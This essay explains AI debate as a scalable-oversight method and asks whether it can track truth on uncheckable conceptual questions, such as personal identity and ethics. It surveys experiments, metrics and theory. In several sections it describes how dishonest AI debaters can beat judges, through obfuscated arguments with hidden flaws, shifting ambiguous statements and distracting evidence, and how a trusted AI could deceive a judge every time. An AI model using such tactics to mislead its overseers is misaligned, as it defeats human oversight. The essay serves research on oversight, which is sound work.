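# Can AI debate track the truth on questions whose answers cannot be checked?

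## AI debate and questions without an answer key

AI debate is a method of supervising artificial intelligence in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question and a judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, picks the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at the AI company OpenAI, proposed it in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way to train systems on problems too hard for their human trainers.

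Developers commonly shape a model's behaviour through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people score the model's answers and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more frequent. This works as long as the scorers can tell good answers from bad ones, even if they couldn't produce the good ones themselves. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019), Irving said that he is bad at gymnastics but knows a graceful flip when he sees one. Other answers look fine but have a hidden flaw, and a person will reject them only if somebody points it out. Sometimes the objection has a hidden flaw too, and the person also needs to hear a reply to it.

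Scalable oversight refers to methods for supervising AI systems on work that people could not evaluate unaided. Michael (2024), in *Empirical Progress on Debate*, gives the example of a long report on public policy or scientific experiments, written by an AI for readers who don't understand the science. Debate is one of several proposed ways for AI to help such readers. Most tests of debate have used questions whose answers the experimenters already knew, which leaves open how well it would work when nobody can check the answer.

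### One debate, turn by turn

A debate begins with a question that both debaters see, and each debater then states an answer. In the example from Irving and his co-authors' 2018 proposal, the question is "Where should I go on vacation?" and Alice says Alaska while Bob says Bali. The debaters in that proposal choose their own answers and may choose the same one. Experimenters usually assign the answers instead, so that one debater (the true side) defends the correct answer and the other (the false side) defends an incorrect one. This lets them measure how often the false side wins.

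The debaters now take turns making short statements. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice replies that the judge can't go to Bali because their passport won't arrive in time. The judge had forgotten about the passport and now prefers Alaska. Bob answers that an expedited passport service takes only two weeks. They continue until they reach a fixed limit or one of them resigns, having nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. The judge, who might be instructed to favour whoever said the most useful true thing, then names a winner.

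The verdict determines the reward. The game is zero-sum, so one debater's gain is the other's loss, and over many debates training adjusts the model towards whatever wins. To save human time, a second model can learn to predict people's verdicts and judge most of the debates. After training, a user can skip the debate and use only the opening answer, on the theory that a model trained this way opens with the answer it could best defend.

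The vacation debate leaves out many relevant points, such as Bali's nicer beaches or the fact that it is currently February. All the relevant points and counterpoints form an enormous branching tree, and the debate follows a single path through it. A debater who changes the subject should lose. If Alice had used her second turn to drop Alaska and propose Hawaii, Bob should have won, because Bali was a sufficient answer to Alaska. Irving and colleagues are betting that one path chosen by two strong opponents is good evidence about the whole tree, which depends on their central claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

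Debate also depends on the opponents being evenly matched. If one debater is much stronger, it can tell lies that the other cannot refute. The usual remedy is self-play, in which both debaters are copies of one model, much as the Go program AlphaZero learned by playing against itself. The opponent then improves at the same rate as the learner, so the game never becomes too easy. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), a study led by Samuel Arnesen, applied self-play to language models.

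To find out whether the second debater adds anything, researchers need something to compare debate with. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, introduced what has become the usual comparison, consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer and the judge questions the expert before deciding. The expert is assigned the right or wrong answer at random, so a judge who believed every consultant would be right half the time. They meant consultancy as a worst-case version of RLHF, in which a persuasive expert faces a person who knows less and nobody else can object. They allowed the consultant twice as much text per turn as a debater so that judges would read about the same amount per round in both settings.

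### Hidden answers, expensive answers and no agreed answer

"The judge doesn't know the answer" can describe three different situations, and evidence that debate works in one may not apply to the others.

In the simplest experiments, somebody knows the answer and the experimenters hide it from the judge. Michael and colleagues had people debate reading-comprehension questions about science-fiction stories of roughly 28,000 characters, which only the debaters could read. The researchers picked questions that most readers got wrong after 45 seconds with the story but all readers got right with unlimited time. On each turn a debater could write 750 characters, including up to 250 of verbatim quotations that the software marked as genuine, so the judge saw at most about 1.8% of an average story per round. Judges started out close to fifty-fifty. They were right in the end in 84% of debates, compared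 with 74% of consultancies, and the debates were about a third shorter.

The debaters behind those figures were people, most of them from New York University's debate team. When GPT-4 argued instead, debate and consultancy performed the same. The experimenters could detect both the success and the failure because they had an answer key. Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth* quotes Sandra Wachter, who studies ethics and law at Oxford, objecting that two later experiments also used questions with clearly right or wrong answers, which many questions outside the laboratory don't have.

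A second kind of question has a definite answer that is very hard to establish. Irving and his co-authors discuss counting the primes up to some huge number, which is far too much work for any judge. Debate can reduce the judge's task to some addition and a test of one number. Suppose Alice claims that there are 26 primes up to 100, when there are 25. Bob asks for the count in each half. Alice correctly says 15 for the numbers up to 50, which forces her to say 11 for the rest, and Bob says the count for the upper half is wrong. She splits that range again, Bob again picks the half with the error, and after a few more rounds they disagree about a single number, say 91. The judge sees that 91 is 7 times 13, and Alice loses. Because every round halves the range, even a count up to a 31-digit number such as 2^100 needs only about a hundred rounds.

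They hoped that something similar would work for a mathematical proof thousands of pages long. Alice names the first faulty line, Bob defends it, and they narrow the dispute to one small inference that a person can check without understanding the rest. Software can now check proofs directly. On November 23, 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s about two closely related formulas, the determinant and the permanent. *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a post on Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch's blog Computational Complexity, explains that the formulas differ only in some plus and minus signs. The determinant is quick to compute, but the new result shows that no comparably small sequence of additions and multiplications gives the permanent. Both proofs come with code for Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal proof. Aaronson remarked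 in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that this certifies them well beyond a mathematics journal's normal requirements. A few days earlier, Levent Alpöge had used Anthropic models to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis. The Lean code for that proof runs to 17.4 million lines (Aaronson, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). No human judge could read that much code, but none needs to because Lean checks it.

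That leaves the questions on which people have not even agreed what would count as settling them. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, call these conceptual questions and define them roughly by two properties:

- We have no realistically accessible ground truth (an answer that someone could establish independently of the argument about it) and no widely accepted method for resolving the question.
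- We can still make progress by considering and debating arguments.

The main examples of conceptual questions are philosophical ones about ethics, free will and the nature of consciousness. To be conceptual in this sense, a question must be open to argument as well as impossible to check. The number of hairs Julius Caesar had on the morning of his death doesn't qualify, because nobody can find it out but there is also little to argue about.

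A question is conceptual if there is no agreed way to answer it, however long it has stood open. Their counterexamples include whether a certain chemical causes cancer, which may take years to find out, though researchers broadly agree on how to do so. Another is the Riemann hypothesis, which they listed in September 2025 as a typical non-conceptual question, when it had been open for 166 years. The events of November 2026 support that classification. Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) now ranks P versus NP as the biggest open problem in mathematics and warns readers not to expect AI to settle it soon, but mathematicians know what a solution would have to look like.

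Many subjects mix the two sorts of question. A computer could check whether a list of requirements for a voting system contradicts itself, because that is a matter of logic. Which requirements a voting system should meet is a conceptual question, and so is whether a formal definition captures what people ordinarily mean by "fair". A proof checker can confirm that a conclusion follows from a definition of fairness, but not that the definition is a good one.

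Debates on checkable questions end differently from debates on conceptual ones. The prime-counting debate ends at the number 91, which the judge can check. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Irving described a similar debate about the power of quantum computers, in which the honest debater keeps demanding specifics until there is a fact the judge can look up. On a conceptual question, the last statement is usually another argument, which the judge has to evaluate. Irving and his colleagues noted this difficulty in 2018, writing that a reader could easily believe in debate for telling cats from dogs in a photograph and doubt it for complex moral questions. Michael rejects the argument that a debate-trained system, being truthful, could simply tell people the right thing to do, because he thinks nobody has a good training signal for such questions.

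### Why AI safety runs into conceptual questions

Much of the planning and research in AI safety depends on questions whose answers cannot be checked. In *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) start from the hope that AI systems will help to reduce the risks of AI. Once models can do that work as well as human experts, they might produce far more of it than people do unaided, so it matters a great deal whether they get good at it before they get good at dangerous things. But current training relies on plentiful data and reliable feedback, and models tend to be worse at tasks that neither an experiment nor a proof can check. Reducing AI risk involves many such tasks, including working out how to govern and align AI and how to avoid catastrophic failures of cooperation between AI systems.

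Suppose a company has to decide whether to let its current models do most of the safety research on their successors. It can test the models, but it also has to judge how far good behaviour in a test supports trust outside it, how much risk is acceptable, and what it would mean for a successor to share human values. It can't try the plan first without risking real consequences. Somebody has to weigh the arguments, and if an AI wrote most of them, it may be better at arguing than the person judging them.

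Debate is attractive for these questions because a verdict could replace the missing answer key, both as advice and as a training signal. The missing key also makes debate risky, because nobody can measure the judges' accuracy. Experimenters notice when judges favour the wrong side on a reading-comprehension question, but if judges do so on a question of safety strategy, the error will go undetected and training will still reward the winning style of argument.

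### An example: the woman in the scanner

A puzzle about personal identity shows what a debate on a conceptual question looks like. It is a standard case in philosophy, best known from the work of Derek Parfit. A machine scans a woman in complete detail, destroys her body, and builds an exact replica in another city out of new material. The replica remembers her childhood, has her temper and intends to keep her appointments. Is it the same person? One debater says yes and the other says no, and the argument might go through four steps:

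- (a) Yes, because her memory and character carry over.
- (b) The machine could make two copies, and they cannot both be her.
- (c) Survival requires that there be only one copy.
- (d) Whether I survive cannot depend on what happens to someone else.

The debater who says yes puts forward (a) and (c), and the opponent answers with (b) and (d).

Step (b) applies the reason given in (a) to two copies. If memory and character are enough to make a copy the same person as the original woman, then a copy in Lisbon and a copy in Oslo are both her. But then they must also be the same person as each other, and they plainly aren't, since one can be asleep while the other is eating breakfast. So the reason in (a) can't be right as stated. Step (c) repairs it by adding the condition that nobody else has an equal claim to be her, which is true in the original story.

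Step (d) is an objection to the repair in (c). Suppose the copy in Lisbon has just opened its eyes. According to (c), whether the woman has survived now depends on whether a technician in Oslo presses a button to make the second copy. Pressing it would change nothing about the body or memories in Lisbon, and the person there might live for forty years without hearing about it. The button press seems the wrong sort of fact for someone's survival to depend on.

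The two debaters can agree on everything the machine does, down to every cell and memory, and still give opposite answers, so no further measurement will decide between them. The argument has still made some progress, because anyone who defends (a) after hearing (b) has to add something to (a) or explain how two people could both be her. It is less clear what (d) achieves, because some philosophers accept that survival can depend on events elsewhere and keep a version of (c). If Parfit is right that being the same person isn't what matters in survival, both debaters have been arguing about the wrong thing.

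## What tracking the truth means, and how to test for it without answers

A debate tracks the truth if a verdict is more likely when it is true than when it is false. If X is one of the two answers, this means that

P(verdict for X | X is true) > P(verdict for X | X is false),

where P(A | B) is the probability of A given B. The ratio of the two probabilities determines how far a verdict should change anyone's mind.

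Suppose the true side wins 70% of debates, whichever side that is. The judge then picks X 70% of the time when X is true and 30% of the time when it is false. Someone who thought X had a 50% chance of being true should raise that to 70% after a verdict for X, but someone who started at 10% should raise it to only about 21%. Out of 1,000 questions on which X has a 10% chance of being true, X is true on 100, and the judge picks it on 70 of those. X is false on the other 900, and the judge picks it on 270 of those. So only 70 of the 340 verdicts for X are right, which is about 21%.

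A judge who picks X 80% of the time whether or not X is true has a ratio of 1, so the verdict is no evidence about whether X is true. But this judge will look dependable, because a second debate on the same question will usually end the same way. The judge may even score well. If X is correct on 80% of the test questions, the judge will be right on 68% of them, almost as many as in the debates that do track the truth.

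### Why accuracy can mislead

Experimenters can deal with that problem by making each side correct equally often, but accuracy has other problems that are harder to fix. Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, imagine a protocol called OpenTrust, in which an AI chooses an answer and the judge believes it. When they let Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose its side on school maths problems, it chose the correct one over 90% of the time. OpenTrust would produce very accurate judges even though nobody would be checking the AI's answers, and a model with a reason to lie could deceive the judge every time.

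They propose to measure how much an AI gains by arguing for the truth. The experimenters run a protocol twice on the same question, with the AI arguing for the true answer in one run and for the false answer in the other. Each time they record the probability that the judge gives to the answer the AI defended. The agent score difference is then

log p(true) − log p(false).

If the judge assigns probability 0.8 to an honest AI's answer and 0.6 to a lying AI's answer, the difference is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29. The two probabilities come from separate runs, so they don't have to add up to 1. A gullible judge might give 0.95 in both runs, making the difference zero. In a debate between two copies of one model that write at the same time, both runs produce the same transcript. The probabilities then add up to 1, and the measure is equivalent to scoring the judge.

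Sudhir and colleagues tried this on 100 grade-school maths problems with plausible wrong answers. The judge was a weak model, GPT-4o mini, and some debaters had a calculator. They replaced the logs with Brier scores, which are based on squared errors, to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. The measure then equals twice the gap between the two probabilities, so its maximum is 2.

| Protocol | Agent score difference |
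|---|---|
| Debate, four versions | 1.37 to 1.42 |
| Judge alone, with no AI argument | 1.24 |
| One argument for one side, as a stand-in for RLHF | 1.23 |
| Consultancy, four versions | 0.28 to 0.37 |

The consultancy judge gave a consultant's answer only 14 to 18 percentage points more when it was right than when it was wrong. The gap was about 62 points for the judge alone, and debate raised it by seven to nine points. So on these easy problems, debate helped the judge a little, while talking to a consultant made its judgments much worse. Consultancy is therefore a very easy baseline for debate to beat.

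The agent score difference is close to what we would want to know about any debate, but computing it requires an answer key. Sudhir and colleagues acknowledge that protocols that do well on their benchmark may work only where ground truth is available. For conceptual questions, researchers must rely on indirect tests.

### Testing on questions that do have answers

The most common substitute is to test debate on checkable questions and assume that the results carry over to uncheckable ones. In the standard design, which Michael calls sandwiching, a non-expert uses a protocol such as debate to supervise an AI, and the experimenters test whether this brings the non-expert up to an expert's level. If it does, experts might be able to use the same protocol to supervise work beyond their own level.

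Whether better arguments tend to have truer conclusions matters especially for conceptual questions. *Validating a forced-choice method for eliciting quality-of-reasoning judgments* (Marcoci, Webb and colleagues, 2023) tested this on problems with known solutions, including syllogisms, probability puzzles and working out where someone took a photograph. Teams of volunteers wrote 279 explanations of their answers. Raters saw two explanations for the same problem and picked the better justified one. When one answer was more accurate than the other, novices picked its explanation 62.2% of the time, and people with expertise in judging reasoning picked it 74.4% of the time. By the definition above, the raters' judgments of argument quality tracked the truth, though not very strongly.

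Tests like these can expose a judge who is persuaded by fluent nonsense. If judges can't identify the correct side when the answer is known, there is little reason to trust them on ethics. But the tests would miss any weakness that appears only on conceptual questions. Most of the problems that Marcoci and colleagues used included all the information needed to solve them, so a rater could work out the answer and see which team had it.

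Results don't always carry over even from one checkable subject to another. Debate helped in the experiment with science-fiction stories, but Michael reports that Google DeepMind found no such benefit on exam-style questions without a text. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith adds that philosophy is at an unusual disadvantage. Long-range forecasters can at least grade similar forecasts over shorter periods, but ethics never provides that kind of feedback.

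### Swapping sides, order and wording

A verdict on whether it is permissible to break a promise to save a stranger shouldn't depend on which model argued for which side, who spoke first or the wording of the question. Experimenters can change each of these and rerun the debate without knowing the answer.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) did this with moral dilemmas and contentious questions of opinion in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*. In the debates where both sides wrote simultaneously, each pair of models debated each question twice, swapping sides the second time, and the judge saw the arguments from each debate in both orders. With four models, that made 24 verdicts per question.

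They had first asked each model for its own opinion, five times per question and then again in different words. They discarded every question on which rewording changed any model's answer, which left 145 of the original 300. They treated the remaining opinions as the truth, so "lying" meant arguing against one's own belief. This shows whether a judge favours sincere debaters, but if a model is sincerely wrong, a judge who tracks its beliefs will be wrong too.

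Swapping exposes verdicts that depend on things that should be irrelevant, such as the order of speaking, which does affect some debates. It would miss a prejudice about the subject itself. A judge who finds every utilitarian conclusion repugnant will reject them all, whatever the order or wording, like the judge who picks X 80% of the time.

### Consistency across related questions

Answers can also contradict each other. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) gives the example of a model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup. It must also give Argentina at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. Otherwise, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong, though nobody can say which.

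They found such errors even in Leela Chess Zero, a chess program far stronger than any human. Turning or mirroring the board changed the program's estimate of a player's winning chances by up to 69% in some positions where doing so makes no difference to the game. When they asked GPT-3.5-turbo to make bail decisions, it was sometimes more willing to release a suspect who had committed more crimes.

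The same check works for debates. Suppose a judge decides in three separate debates that the copy in Lisbon is the woman from the scanner, that the copy in Oslo is also her, and that the two copies are different people. At least one verdict must be wrong. Cooper and colleagues have built ACCoRD, a benchmark of such checks. They regard inconsistency as good evidence that a model's reasoning on those questions can't be trusted by default.

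It is less clear what passing a consistency check shows about a judge. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, compared consistency with accuracy on events whose outcomes were already known. The more consistent forecasters were generally more accurate. The correlation was above 0.9 for some checks, such as those on conditional probabilities, but weak for others.

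They then built a forecaster that looked for contradictions in its own answers and adjusted the probabilities to remove them. It did better on the checks they had optimised for, but it was no more consistent on other checks and its forecasts were no more accurate. Good forecasters seem to tend towards consistency, but forcing a forecaster to be consistent doesn't make it good. Training judges to pass consistency checks might therefore ruin the checks as evidence.

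*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) identified a more basic problem with a method that tries to find out what a model knows. The method searches the model's internal activity for a signal that takes opposite values for a statement and its negation. The paper proved that any yes-or-no property of the questions can meet this requirement perfectly, even if it has nothing to do with truth.

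One experiment added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of film reviews. The method often learned to detect which word was added, and did no better than chance at telling whether the review was positive. When the experimenters added a remark about what somebody called Alice thought of the film, it learned Alice's opinion. These results concern probes of a model's internals, but the same logic applies to judges, because a judge who agreed with Alice about everything would be exactly as consistent as she is.

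### Agreement between systems and with experts

If several AI systems are finding the truth, they should agree. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog suggests trusting them on the subjects where they do and being more careful elsewhere. Their agreement is stronger evidence when they are more independent. In the earlier example, one debate's verdict raised belief in an answer from 10% to 21%. A second, fully independent verdict for the same answer would raise it to 38%. But if the second system learned from the same texts and has the same biases, it might have given that verdict even if it were wrong, and the belief should stay near 21%.

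Comparing systems therefore exposes a single model's quirks but misses errors all the models share. There might also be no convergence to find. Bentham's Bulldog allows that an ideal Kantian and an ideal utilitarian could be equally good philosophers and still disagree.

Another possibility is to compare verdicts with what experts conclude after hours of reading and discussion. This would catch a judge who accepts arguments whose flaws take time to see. It works better for single arguments than for conclusions, because experts agree more readily on single arguments. It can't catch mistakes the experts share. Carlsmith points out that observing a consensus among philosophers doesn't show that the consensus is right. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, the researcher Carl Shulman mentions the scholars who defended the divine right of kings while living on royal money.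 Anyone who had scored debates against those scholars' considered opinion would have marked the doctrine's critics as wrong.

### Shulman's proposal

In the same interview, Shulman suggests using checkable questions to decide how an AI should reason, then applying the same methods to questions nobody can check.

Researchers start with a list of reasoning rules in ordinary language, such as committing to a hypothesis before looking at the data, or asking whether an argument would seem equally good if it favoured the other political party. A person or a second AI can check whether an answer follows each rule. Researchers then measure how the rules affect performance on questions with known answers and keep those that help. They should keep as few as possible, because a long enough list could contain the answers themselves.

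Next they train an AI to get falsehoods past the rules. They keep improving the rules until lying fails and telling the truth still works, and only then apply them to philosophy or politics. Shulman cites Registered Reports as an example of how much one rule can achieve. A journal accepts or rejects these studies before anyone has seen the results. Perhaps half of ordinary findings in prestigious journals hold up when other scientists repeat the work, while findings from Registered Reports hold up about as often as they should.

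Shulman would also test the rules on past discoveries, for example by checking whether an AI that followed them would have predicted quantum mechanics from only the data available in 1900. But few discoveries that large can serve as independent tests. As Shulman says, an AI that has been corrected about quantum mechanics has already learned something about whether nuclear weapons are possible.

Experimenters could select debate rules in the same way, by varying the number of turns or the instructions to the judge and keeping whatever best separates the true side from the false side on checkable questions.

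Bentham's Bulldog calls this "the Carl plan" and raises the main objection to it, which is that the best methods for checkable questions may not be the best for the rest. Reasoning about the physical world may mostly mean finding simple theories that fit the data, whereas ethics may also require starting from the right intuitions. Two AIs could do equally well at physics and forecasting, yet when a moral principle clashes with a strong intuition about a particular case, one might give up the principle and the other the intuition. They would disagree about much of ethics, and their physics scores would not show which was right.

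Bentham's Bulldog replies that if even this plan fails, it is hard to see how anyone could be sure of the right answers. A reader commenting on the essay in Forethought's newsletter disagreed, arguing that people could adjust for the differences between the two kinds of question through careful reasoning. Someone else proposed also testing the AIs on unverifiable questions where people are already confident of the answer. The reader thought this left open how to decide which answers count as right, a problem that also arises with expert agreement.

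The objection seems stronger against some rules than others. A rule against misquoting an opponent, or against accepting an argument only when it suits one's own side, should be useful on any subject. But success in physics does little to support a rule about how much weight to give moral intuitions.

### What there is to track in ethics

The definition of truth-tracking assumes that X is either true or false, and philosophers disagree about what could make a moral claim true.

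Moral realists, in the usual sense, think there are moral facts that don't depend on anyone's attitudes. On this view, if medical experiments on pigs are wrong, they would still be wrong even if every human approved of them after unlimited reflection. A debate would then have to track something that all its judges and all the experts could be wrong about.

On attitude-dependent views, moral truths are truths about what people value, or would value if they were well informed and had thought carefully. A debate would then have to track a fact about people. Bentham's Bulldog thinks this would be easier for AI to find out, because one can verify what people would care about in other circumstances. Giving people information and time to think, then seeing what they value, would verify this to some extent. But Michael describes an "idealization gap", which arises because the feedback ought to come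 from an ideal version of the person who doesn't exist.

Michael proposes an experiment in which an AI helps someone reflect on what they want and describe it better. The test is whether that person, looking back, thinks the new description is an improvement. He accepts that an AI could manipulate someone into thinking so. Carlsmith imagines an AI that can predict which of two answers a person will give, depending on how it presents the question. Somebody has to decide which presentation was fair before either answer can count as what the person would think on reflection, and that is also a conceptual question.

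Carlsmith notes that people might also reflect in different ways and end up with different values. Two judges could then reach opposite verdicts on the pigs and both be right, each about their own values. For the definition to apply, X would have to specify whose values it concerns. Disagreement between two AI systems would no longer prove that one of them was wrong, since they might be tracking different people's values. Agreement with a person's own reflective judgement would be much stronger evidence than it is for a realist, provided nobody had manipulated that person.

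Nobody can check which of these views is correct, as Bentham's Bulldog also points out. Even if ethics does depend on attitudes, other conceptual questions, such as whether God exists, don't.

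## Why honesty is supposed to win, and what that requires

A debate can track the truth only if the truth gives its defender some advantage. Irving and colleagues conjectured that it does, because "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A lie has to fit everything else the judge might find out. Whenever the honest debater asks for details, the liar must invent more, and the honest debater needs to show only that one of them is false.

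"AI safety via debate" describes an informal test in which two human debaters argued over whether a photograph showed a cat or a dog. The debaters could see the photograph but the judge couldn't, and each debater could reveal one pixel. Suppose Alice truthfully says that the photo shows a cat, and that the middle of a small rectangle she has drawn is its green eye. Bob, who has to argue for a dog, says that the green is a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would also be green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Bob needs another story, and eventually they disagree about the colour of a single pixel, which Alice reveals. Lying was extremely difficult among players who knew the game.

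Another experiment used handwritten digits, with software as the judge and both debaters. The judge identified a digit correctly 59.4% of the time from six random pixels. When an honest and a dishonest debater took turns choosing the six pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time. Its win rate fell to 74.4% when the dishonest debater didn't have to name a digit in advance and could adapt the lie during the game.

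In both games, nobody can fake a pixel. Irving and colleagues consider it an empirical question whether their conjecture holds in any other setting, though they had a theoretical reason to hope it would.

### The argument from complexity theory

Complexity theory sorts problems by how much time and memory a computer needs to solve them. Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a fast algorithm H, whose running time is at most some fixed power of the question's length ("polynomial time"). Alone, H can answer only fairly easy questions, but it can handle harder ones if an AI proposes a solution for it to check. For example, a timetable without clashes may be hard to find but is easy to check.

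Adding an opponent extends the range again. Alice makes a statement x, Bob replies with y, and H decides. Alice can force a win on question q if

there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) = 1,

where 1 is a verdict for Alice. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every". If longer questions can have longer debates, perfect players can settle every problem in the class PSPACE. These are the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. They include working out who wins a board game with a limited number of moves if both sides play perfectly.

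The judge has little to do because the debaters keep halving the disputed claim, as in the prime-counting debate. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) presents a theory in which the number of queries the judge needs grows only logarithmically. The paper leaves open what happens when some of those queries are about human values.

These proofs give both debaters unlimited computing power, so Bob always knows which half contains the error. They also assume that the judge is right about the last small step. Irving and colleagues call their result an analogy and list several ways it could fail with people. Debate cannot settle whether a coin landed heads if nobody can reveal the coin. An argument may need a concept that the judge doesn't have. Many conclusions depend on several lines of evidence at once, while a debate follows only one. Alice could summarise all the evidence and let Bob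 attack any part of the summary, but it is unclear whether this works when the parts combine in a more complicated way than addition.

### Why rivals might disclose everything

In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), the economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts had already studied when a decision-maker can rely on people with a stake in the decision. In their model, these people can withhold information but cannot fake it, because the decision-maker can verify whatever they disclose.

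A shrewd buyer assumes that a house seller who withholds a surveyor's report has a bad one. Sellers with excellent reports therefore show them. That makes silence look worse, so sellers with fairly good reports show theirs too, and so on until only the worst houses come without a report. This works with a single seller, but the buyer has to know what reports exist and what the seller wants.

A naive buyer can do just as well if two informed parties want opposite things. Suppose a neighbour wants the sale to fall through and has a copy of the report. The neighbour gains by showing it if the buyer is about to pay too much, and the seller gains by showing it if the buyer is about to walk away from a sound house. Milgrom and Roberts found that sufficiently opposed interests can make up for the decision-maker's lack of knowledge and shrewdness, though competition alone is not enough in general.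 The zero-sum reward in AI debate makes the debaters' interests completely opposed.

The debates about science-fiction stories came close to these conditions, since the software marked which quotations were genuine. The debate about the woman in the scanner does not come close, because everybody already knows what the machine does, so there is nothing to disclose. A debater can assert that survival cannot depend on what happens to someone else, but there is no document to check that claim against.

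### A model in which honesty sometimes loses

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, built a simple mathematical model to find out when the honest answer wins. In the model, the world is a list of features, and the correct answer to the question is some function of them. Both debaters know the whole list. Each argument truthfully reveals one feature, on the assumption that the opponent would expose any lie. The judge knows the probability of each possible world, hears N arguments from each side, and updates correctly on each one. The debater whose answer is closer to the judge's final belief does better.

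If the answer depends on at most N features, an honest debater can reveal them all and the truth wins. With even one more relevant feature, the debate can end up as wrong as possible. Kovařík and Carey describe three kinds of question that cause trouble:

- **Unfair questions.** One side may have much more to prove. Suppose a bridge is safe only if all ten of its cables are sound, each debater has five turns, and the judge thinks each cable is as likely to be sound as not. The honest debater shows five sound cables while the opponent talks about the paintwork. The judge then gives the bridge a 1 in 32 chance of being safe, although it is perfectly safe. Unlike the shrewd house buyer, this judge never wonders why the opponent hasn't produced a bad cable.
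- **Unstable debates.** The answer might depend on whether the number of features of some rare kind is odd or even. The judge never expects another one, so each that turns up reverses a confident opinion, and the last speaker wins.
- **Distracting evidence.** A misleading point may take one turn to raise and several to explain away. A liar can keep raising such points until the judge runs out of patience.

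Debate does better when each argument is a separate piece of evidence, as when someone weighs the pros and cons of a car. Each argument then shifts the judge's log-odds by a fixed amount, regardless of the other arguments. The order of the arguments doesn't matter, and the judge can stop as soon as the losing side's remaining arguments are too weak to change the result.

The model also supports one of the tests that need no answer key. If strong debaters leave the judge at 80% with one speaking order and 40% with the other, the debate can be wrong by at least 20 percentage points.

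The scanner debate could easily fail this requirement. A judge might lean towards yes after the point about memory and character (a), towards no after the two copies (b), back to yes after the repair (c), and to no again after the objection to it (d). Then (d) would win because it came last. Irving and colleagues suggest asking for the judge's opinion after each statement, which would reveal this pattern.

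The scanner case also differs from Kovařík and Carey's model in a way that no change of order would fix. The judge in the model knows how the features determine the answer and is only missing some of the features. In the scanner case everyone knows the features, but they disagree about which of them make someone the same person.

### Obfuscated arguments

Kovařík and Carey's debaters know everything about the world. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano found that the honest side can lose its advantage when debaters know less than that, as real ones do. They ran debates between people, including many on physics questions, and changed the rules whenever liars found a new trick. Some liars made an ambiguous statement and later chose whichever meaning suited them. To counter this, Barnes and Christiano let the opponent question a copy of the debater from the moment of the statement, which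 wouldn't know how the debate had gone since.

They found no remedy for the obfuscated argument, a long argument containing a flaw that neither debater can locate. Making one is simple. The liar picks a claim that would probably be true if the liar's answer were right, but has about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The liar then argues that the claim is true and supports the answer, and repeats this many times. This produces many plausible claims, some of them false, and neither debater knows which.

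Suppose an argument has 100 independent steps, all of which must hold, and each is 99% likely to be sound. The chance that all of them are sound is 0.99^100, or about 37%. The honest debater can correctly say that the argument probably fails, but if the judge asks where, the debater can truthfully say only that each step has a 1% chance of being wrong. If exactly one step is bad, a judge who checks ten at random will miss it 90% of the time. To be 90% sure of the whole argument, the judge would need to be about 99.9% sure of every step.

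The judge can't reject all arguments of this kind, because a liar can also claim that a sound 100-step argument must contain a mistake somewhere. Whether or not the argument is sound, the judge sees a long argument whose steps hold up when checked, and the debaters disagree about whether it is likely to contain a flaw.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with a huge number that is the product of two primes. A fast test shows that the number isn't prime, without revealing its factors. The liar says that it is prime, because it has no factor below some number X and none above X. One of those claims must be false. But an honest debater who could always tell which one could find the factors, and finding them is so hard that encryption relies on the difficulty.

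They concluded that we can trust an argument only if it is small enough to search for flaws, or robust enough that a few flaws don't undermine it. They believe many important decisions lack such an argument. Experts are often justified in being 90% sure of something without being able to lay out steps a layperson could check.

Short arguments can cause similar trouble in philosophy. Anselm's ontological argument tries to prove that God exists from the definition of God. Many philosophers are sure that it goes wrong somewhere, but they disagree about where.

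### Doubly-efficient debate: writing out every step

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids hidden flaws by making Alice write out her whole argument in steps that a person could judge. Bob looks through them and points to one he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. An honest debater needs only a polynomial amount of work to win, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. If judgements never vary, the judge has to make the same number of them however long the argument is.

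This works only if Alice can produce a complete argument that a person could check given enough time. She can no longer sketch an argument and fill in only the part that Bob disputes.

The paper also has a version for judgements on which people often disagree. Suppose Alice is reviewing the research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and leaves out a study because she judges its method to be clearly flawed. She must also predict what share of people would agree with her, say 75%. If Bob objects, the question goes to human raters. Alice wins if close to 75% of them agree with her, and otherwise Bob wins.

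This version assumes a form of stability called a Lipschitz condition. If the probabilities of all the judgements shift by at most ε, the probability of the final answer must shift by less than K times ε, for some constant K. The number of human judgements required grows with K², so the protocol saves work only when K is well below the square root of the number of steps.

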